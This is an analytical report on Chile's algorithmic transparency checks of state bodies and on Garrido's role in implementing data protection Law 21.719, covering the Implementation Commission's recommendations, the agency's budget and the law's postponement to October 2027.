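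In September 2025 the Council checked how this was going by sending information requests to 18 central government bodies and reviewing websites. It chose those bodies because it had identified a potential use of automated decision systems there, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

According to the article, ten bodies reported having such systems, but it lists only nine. Six of the ten had no algorithmic transparency section on their websites. The Council also looked at ten other bodies that had the section. Three had published information there, and the other seven said they had no such systems.

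These are poor results, but the check came only a few months after the guide. The seven bodies that reported having no systems may also have been right, though 14 bodies said the same in 2021 despite public evidence that they had them.

González's point about capacity is a good reason to be lenient with a small municipality, but it is less convincing here because the Council was checking central government bodies, including the public health insurer and the electoral service. The Council could make publication compulsory for bodies like these and give municipalities more time.

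A binding rule wouldn't solve everything either. The law already requires public bodies to answer information requests, yet five of the 18 didn't provide everything the Council asked for and a sixth replied late. Some may have had lawful grounds for withholding material. One of the five was the Undersecretariat of Education, which had reported using the school admission system.

Still, the requests revealed systems at six bodies that hadn't opened the voluntary section. This is fairly good evidence that agencies disclose more when the law requires it than when they are merely invited to, even if they comply imperfectly. In her 2025 column, González suggested that the recommendations might eventually lead to a public register of algorithms and a central portal, but she didn't propose making publication compulsory.

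## What part has Garrido played in Chile's data protection and AI laws?

Garrido advised on the bill that became Law 21.719, Chile's new data protection law, and then chaired the commission on how to implement it. In GobLab slides on the need for legal certainty, Garrido also describes what a supervisory authority needs, including qualified members, transparent appointments, its own staff and an independent annual budget. Chile has since had trouble with most of these requirements.

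### Why Chile replaced its old law

Law 19.628 made Chile the first country in Latin America with a general data protection law, according to the list in Garrido's slides. But in its first report, *Primer informe de la Comisión de Implementación* (Comisión Asesora Ministerial, 2025), the Implementation Commission considered the law unenforceable in practice, especially against companies, because it had no supervisory agency and no clear list of offences with direct penalties.

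The public sector did somewhat better because the Transparency Council took on part of the job, mostly from 2018. The Council still had to work with rules Congress wrote before social media.

Governments of the left and right proposed reforms in 2008, 2012 and 2017. The 2017 proposal, merged with a bill from members of Congress, became Law 21.719. The lower house heard more than a hundred presentations, and its committee met 27 times. The Senate then rejected 22 of the lower house's amendments, so a joint committee settled the text. Congress approved the law in August 2024, and the official gazette published it that December, to take effect two years later.

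The commission credited much of this success to a working group of government representatives, congressional advisers and a stable group of data protection experts. Garrido was advising on the bill, but the commission didn't name the experts or say who proposed what, so no particular article can be traced to her. Her own commission wrote this account, so it may slightly overstate the experts' contribution.

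One of the working group's aims was to match the European Union's data protection regulation. If the EU recognises Chile's protection as adequate, companies can move personal data between the two more easily.

The new law makes it much clearer that public bodies have to comply. Its first article, in the text published by Diario Oficial (2024), covers all processing of personal data by people and organisations, expressly including public bodies. The law also introduces penalties for everyone responsible for personal data and creates the Data Protection Agency to apply them. It classifies data about people's socioeconomic situation as sensitive, which gives them stronger protection. This could matter a great deal to agencies that decide on subsidies, since they often need to know who is poor.

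### The Implementation Commission

President Gabriel Boric's government created the commission on 5 June 2025 through the decree *Crea Comisión Asesora Ministerial para la Implementación de la Ley N° 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2025). Five of its eleven members, including the director of the national cybersecurity agency, held government posts. The decree lists no office for the other six, who included Garrido. All eleven worked unpaid and in a personal capacity, so their work did not bind the institutions they came from.

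The commission could only advise. Its job was to work out what the government needed to do, help with regulations and suggest changes to the law, with a timetable for each proposal. It decided by majority vote of the members present. As chair, Garrido called and led the meetings, dealt with the ministry that coordinates the president's programme, and had the deciding vote in a tie. The role gave her influence over the agenda, but she couldn't order a ministry to act.

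The ministry wanted members from business, universities and civil society as well as government. Garrido was working for a law firm at the time, and the decree has no specific rule on conflicts of interest. The ministry does publish minutes of the meetings and the papers that outside speakers submitted.

The commission's minutes are the best evidence of Garrido's own role. According to *Acta decimosegunda sesión* (Comisión Asesora Ministerial, 2025), she proposed a separate report on the public sector after another member, Marcelo Drago, suggested that the commission also look at how the state would comply. She wanted the report to inform a presidential instruction, which could reach ministries without waiting for the new agency.

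In December 2025 she asked a representative of the body that oversees state companies whether some of them could claim to be exempt because their founding laws say that only laws that mention them apply to them. According to *Acta vigesimoquinta sesión* (Comisión Asesora Ministerial, 2025), the representative replied that it would depend on each board, but that the clause was usually read more narrowly. The commission's next report concluded that state companies should follow the same general rules as private ones. In this case at least, the commission's recommendation fits the concern Garrido raised, although other members may have shared it.

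### Sixty days to set up an agency

In its first report, delivered on 21 July 2025, the commission was mainly concerned about timing. Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and the government had to appoint the agency's three board members in the 60 days before that date.

The trouble was that many of the law's duties depended on instructions that only the agency could issue. For example, some uses of personal data require an impact assessment, but companies and public bodies would need guidance on which uses count and how to carry one out. The commission listed eleven measures that it thought the agency had to complete before the law started:

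- **Very urgent:** standard contract clauses for sending data abroad; a fast way to recognise countries that the EU already considers adequate; rules for checking the identity of people who make requests; a list of data uses that need an impact assessment; and guidance on carrying out the assessments.
- **Urgent:** separate standards for organisations of different sizes and risks; a system for reporting data breaches; and model contracts with suppliers that process data.
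- **Less urgent:** rules on what people can be charged for access to their data; a process for certifying companies' compliance programmes; and a method for deciding whom to inspect.

The commission called it plainly unrealistic to do all this in 60 days. The agency would also have a legal duty to answer every complaint from its first day, even without the staff or procedures to do so. The commission therefore recommended that the board and an initial staff start work by June 2026.

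Garrido made the same argument about certainty in her slides. Without guidance, a hospital doesn't know what it has to do, and its patients don't know what to expect. The timetable looks bad even if the government isn't slow, because some of the measures would need public consultation.

### The budget

The commission also thought the planned agency was far too small. The table compares the figures in the government's financial report on the bill with the commission's proposal.

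| | Government's plan | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First-year budget | 1,721 million pesos | 4,178 million pesos |
| Initial staff, besides the board | 19 | 50 |
| Board members | 3 | 3 |
| Monthly pay of the board's president | 7.1 million pesos | 13.5 million pesos |
| Monthly pay of the other members | 6 million pesos | 12 million pesos |

Under the government's plan, the staff would later grow to 30 and the annual budget would fall slightly, to 1,660 million pesos. By comparison, the Transparency Council had 138 staff and 8,585 million pesos a year, and the consumer protection agency had 18,919 million, though neither supervises every organisation in the country that holds personal data.

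The commission also compared Chile's planned budget, about 9 US cents per inhabitant, with 45 cents in Spain, 48 cents in France and $1.69 in the United Kingdom. These figures overstate the gap because Chile is a poorer country. As a share of the economy, the plan was a little under half of what Spain spends, and the commission's proposal would have brought Chile roughly to Spain's level. The proposal was therefore not extravagant, although its first-year figure includes some one-off costs such as furniture and software.

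The commission argued that low salaries would discourage qualified candidates and leave the board more exposed to pressure from the companies it supervises. Heads of comparable Chilean regulators earned about 12 million pesos a month on average, and the law bars board members from having other jobs. The salary gap is easier to show than the claim that closing it would make the board more independent.

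The commission criticised the government's plan for lacking a proper inspection unit, yet its own staffing proposal assigned 12 people to education and promotion and only eight to inspections. It reasoned that a new law needs a sustained effort to teach people their rights and organisations their duties. That may be sensible in the first year, but eight inspectors are very few for all of Chile's companies and public bodies.

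### The later reports and automated decisions

The commission's second report, Comisión Asesora Ministerial (2025), dealt with sending personal data abroad. The fourth, *Cuarto informe de la Comisión de Implementación* (Comisión Asesora Ministerial, 2026), is dated 16 January 2026 and covers many more topics. Garrido had led the discussion of which ones to include, according to *Acta vigesimoséptima sesión* (Comisión Asesora Ministerial, 2026).

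The fourth report followed ten weeks of hearings and an online consultation with 152 participants. Most speakers came from trade associations, companies, universities and regulators. The commission wrote that it had relied on the feeling of industry and the opinion of experts, and some of its recommendations suit companies. For example, it suggested letting them send marketing to people who haven't objected, provided that opting out is easy. It also wanted to limit the definition of sensitive socioeconomic data to poverty and similar vulnerability.

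Other proposals would give the agency or the public more power. The law lets the agency demand documents but doesn't expressly let it inspect premises or systems. The commission wanted Congress to add inspection powers, because documents alone may not show who has access to a database or whether its security works.

The most important proposal for people affected by government algorithms concerns article 8 bis, which gives people a right to object to automated decisions. The commission thought the article, read together with other parts of the law, could apply to public bodies too. But it also recommended changing article 21 to make clear that people could use this right against the state.

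For example, a shop owner could object under article 8 bis if a bank's program turned down a loan application. If the program at Sercotec, the small business agency, rejected the same owner's grant application, the owner might first have to persuade the agency or a court that the article applies. The commission called it arbitrary discrimination to let people learn the reasons for a company's automated decision but not for one made by the state.

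This is close to what Garrido had worked on at GobLab. A right to object would go further than the 2024 transparency recommendations because it would help a particular person with a particular decision, but it would not cover the minority of government systems that use no personal data.

The commission admitted that its hearings had not examined automated decisions in detail. It left the agency to explain how the right works in practice, starting six months after the law takes effect. The commission insisted that the lack of guidance until then would not suspend anyone's rights.

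The decree also required a final report within 180 working days, extendable by 30, after which the commission would dissolve. By my count, the first deadline fell in about March 2026, when the government changed and Garrido became undersecretary. It is unclear whether the commission delivered the report.

### The AI bill

Garrido's work on AI legislation is much harder to trace. It involved a Senate subcommittee on responsibility and bias, and an expert committee advising the Ministry of Science on the AI bill. It is unclear what either group proposed or what Garrido's own position in them was.

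The AI bill was still going through Congress in October 2025, when Amazon spoke to the Implementation Commission about how that bill and a separate data governance bill would fit with Law 21.719. The AI bill and the law overlap considerably. A system that ranks patients using their medical records could fall under both, and a hospital would want to know which authority to follow. The commission recommended permanent working groups and joint guidance among regulators, including the Transparency Council, but its proposals dealt with data protection and did not settle how to regulate AI.

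### From an early start to a postponement

The government followed the commission's advice on timing. The commission had suggested making its changes through the 2026 budget or the yearly law on public sector pay, and the government used the pay law. That law, *Ley 21806* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2026), was published on 5 February 2026. According to The Standard CIO's *2026 y la protección de datos* (2026), it brought the installation of the agency's board forward to June.

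The law firm JDF explains in *Ley de reajuste del sector público y ajustes al régimen de implementación* that the pay bill also let board members start work as soon as they were appointed. Under the original rules, they would have had to wait until the law took effect, which made the 60 days even less useful than they looked.

The Senate then rejected the board on 20 May 2026, when President Kast's three nominees failed to get enough votes, according to *Proposal for board members of the Personal Data Protection Agency is rejected*, an alert from EU SEE, which monitors conditions for civil society. The agency could not open without a board, and an editorial in Diario Financiero (2026) warned that the difficulty of choosing one could weaken the agency's technical legitimacy. The agency would be one of the country's most powerful regulators, able to impose fines of up to about 1,400 million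 pesos.

By August, ministers were considering whether to delay the whole law or change only the agency, according to La República's *Chile evalúa postergar la entrada en vigencia de la Ley de Protección* (2026). In a bill of 1 September, the government proposed delaying the whole law until 1 December 2027, citing the complexity of the new rules and the need to get the agency running, as the law firm Carey reported in *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley que posterga en un año* (2026). The law firm Guerrero (2026) notes that the proposed date also applied to Law 21.719's changes to the laws on consumer protection and access to public information.

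The Senate shortened the delay to end on 15 October 2027 and passed the bill by 33 votes to 6, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027*. The Senate also increased the board from three members to five, who would serve six years without reappointment. To stagger the terms, two of the first five would serve four years and one would serve two.

The lower house approved the postponement in mid-November. By 19 November the bill, which provides for early appointment of the board, was ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). The board will therefore most likely have five members, as in the Senate's version. It is less clear whether the official gazette published the postponement before 1 December, when Law 21.719 would otherwise have taken effect.

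### Was the delay a good idea?

One reason to wait was that there was no agency to issue guidance or hear complaints, a situation the commission had warned about in 2025. Supporters also wanted to give companies and public bodies more time to prepare, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026).

But the commission's remedy had been to open the agency earlier while keeping the law's starting date. In January 2026 it still expected people to have full use of their rights from 1 December. Postponing the whole law leaves them under the 1999 rules for another ten and a half months, and the commission considered those rules unenforceable against most companies.

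Former senator Felipe Harboe proposed a compromise to the Senate's constitution committee in October. The law's substantive rules would remain in force, but the law would be applied in stages. This seems closer to the commission's position than the full delay, although new rights would be less effective without an agency to enforce them.

The extra time may also be wasted. Kenneth Daniels, who runs the security company Widefense, said in 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) that the delay solves nothing unless organisations use it to check how well protected they are. Daniels sells such services, but an opinion column, El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), raised a similar concern about the government. It argued that the delay makes sense only if the authorities use it to appoint the board, set up the agency and publish the guidance on time.

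Garrido does not seem to have commented publicly on the postponement. She belonged to the government that proposed it, so her silence is weak evidence of whether she supported it. The commission's work could be used to argue for or against postponement, since its members wanted organisations to have guidance before the law took effect but never recommended moving the date. The guidance now depends on the Senate approving five board members by a two-thirds majority, after it rejected three in May.
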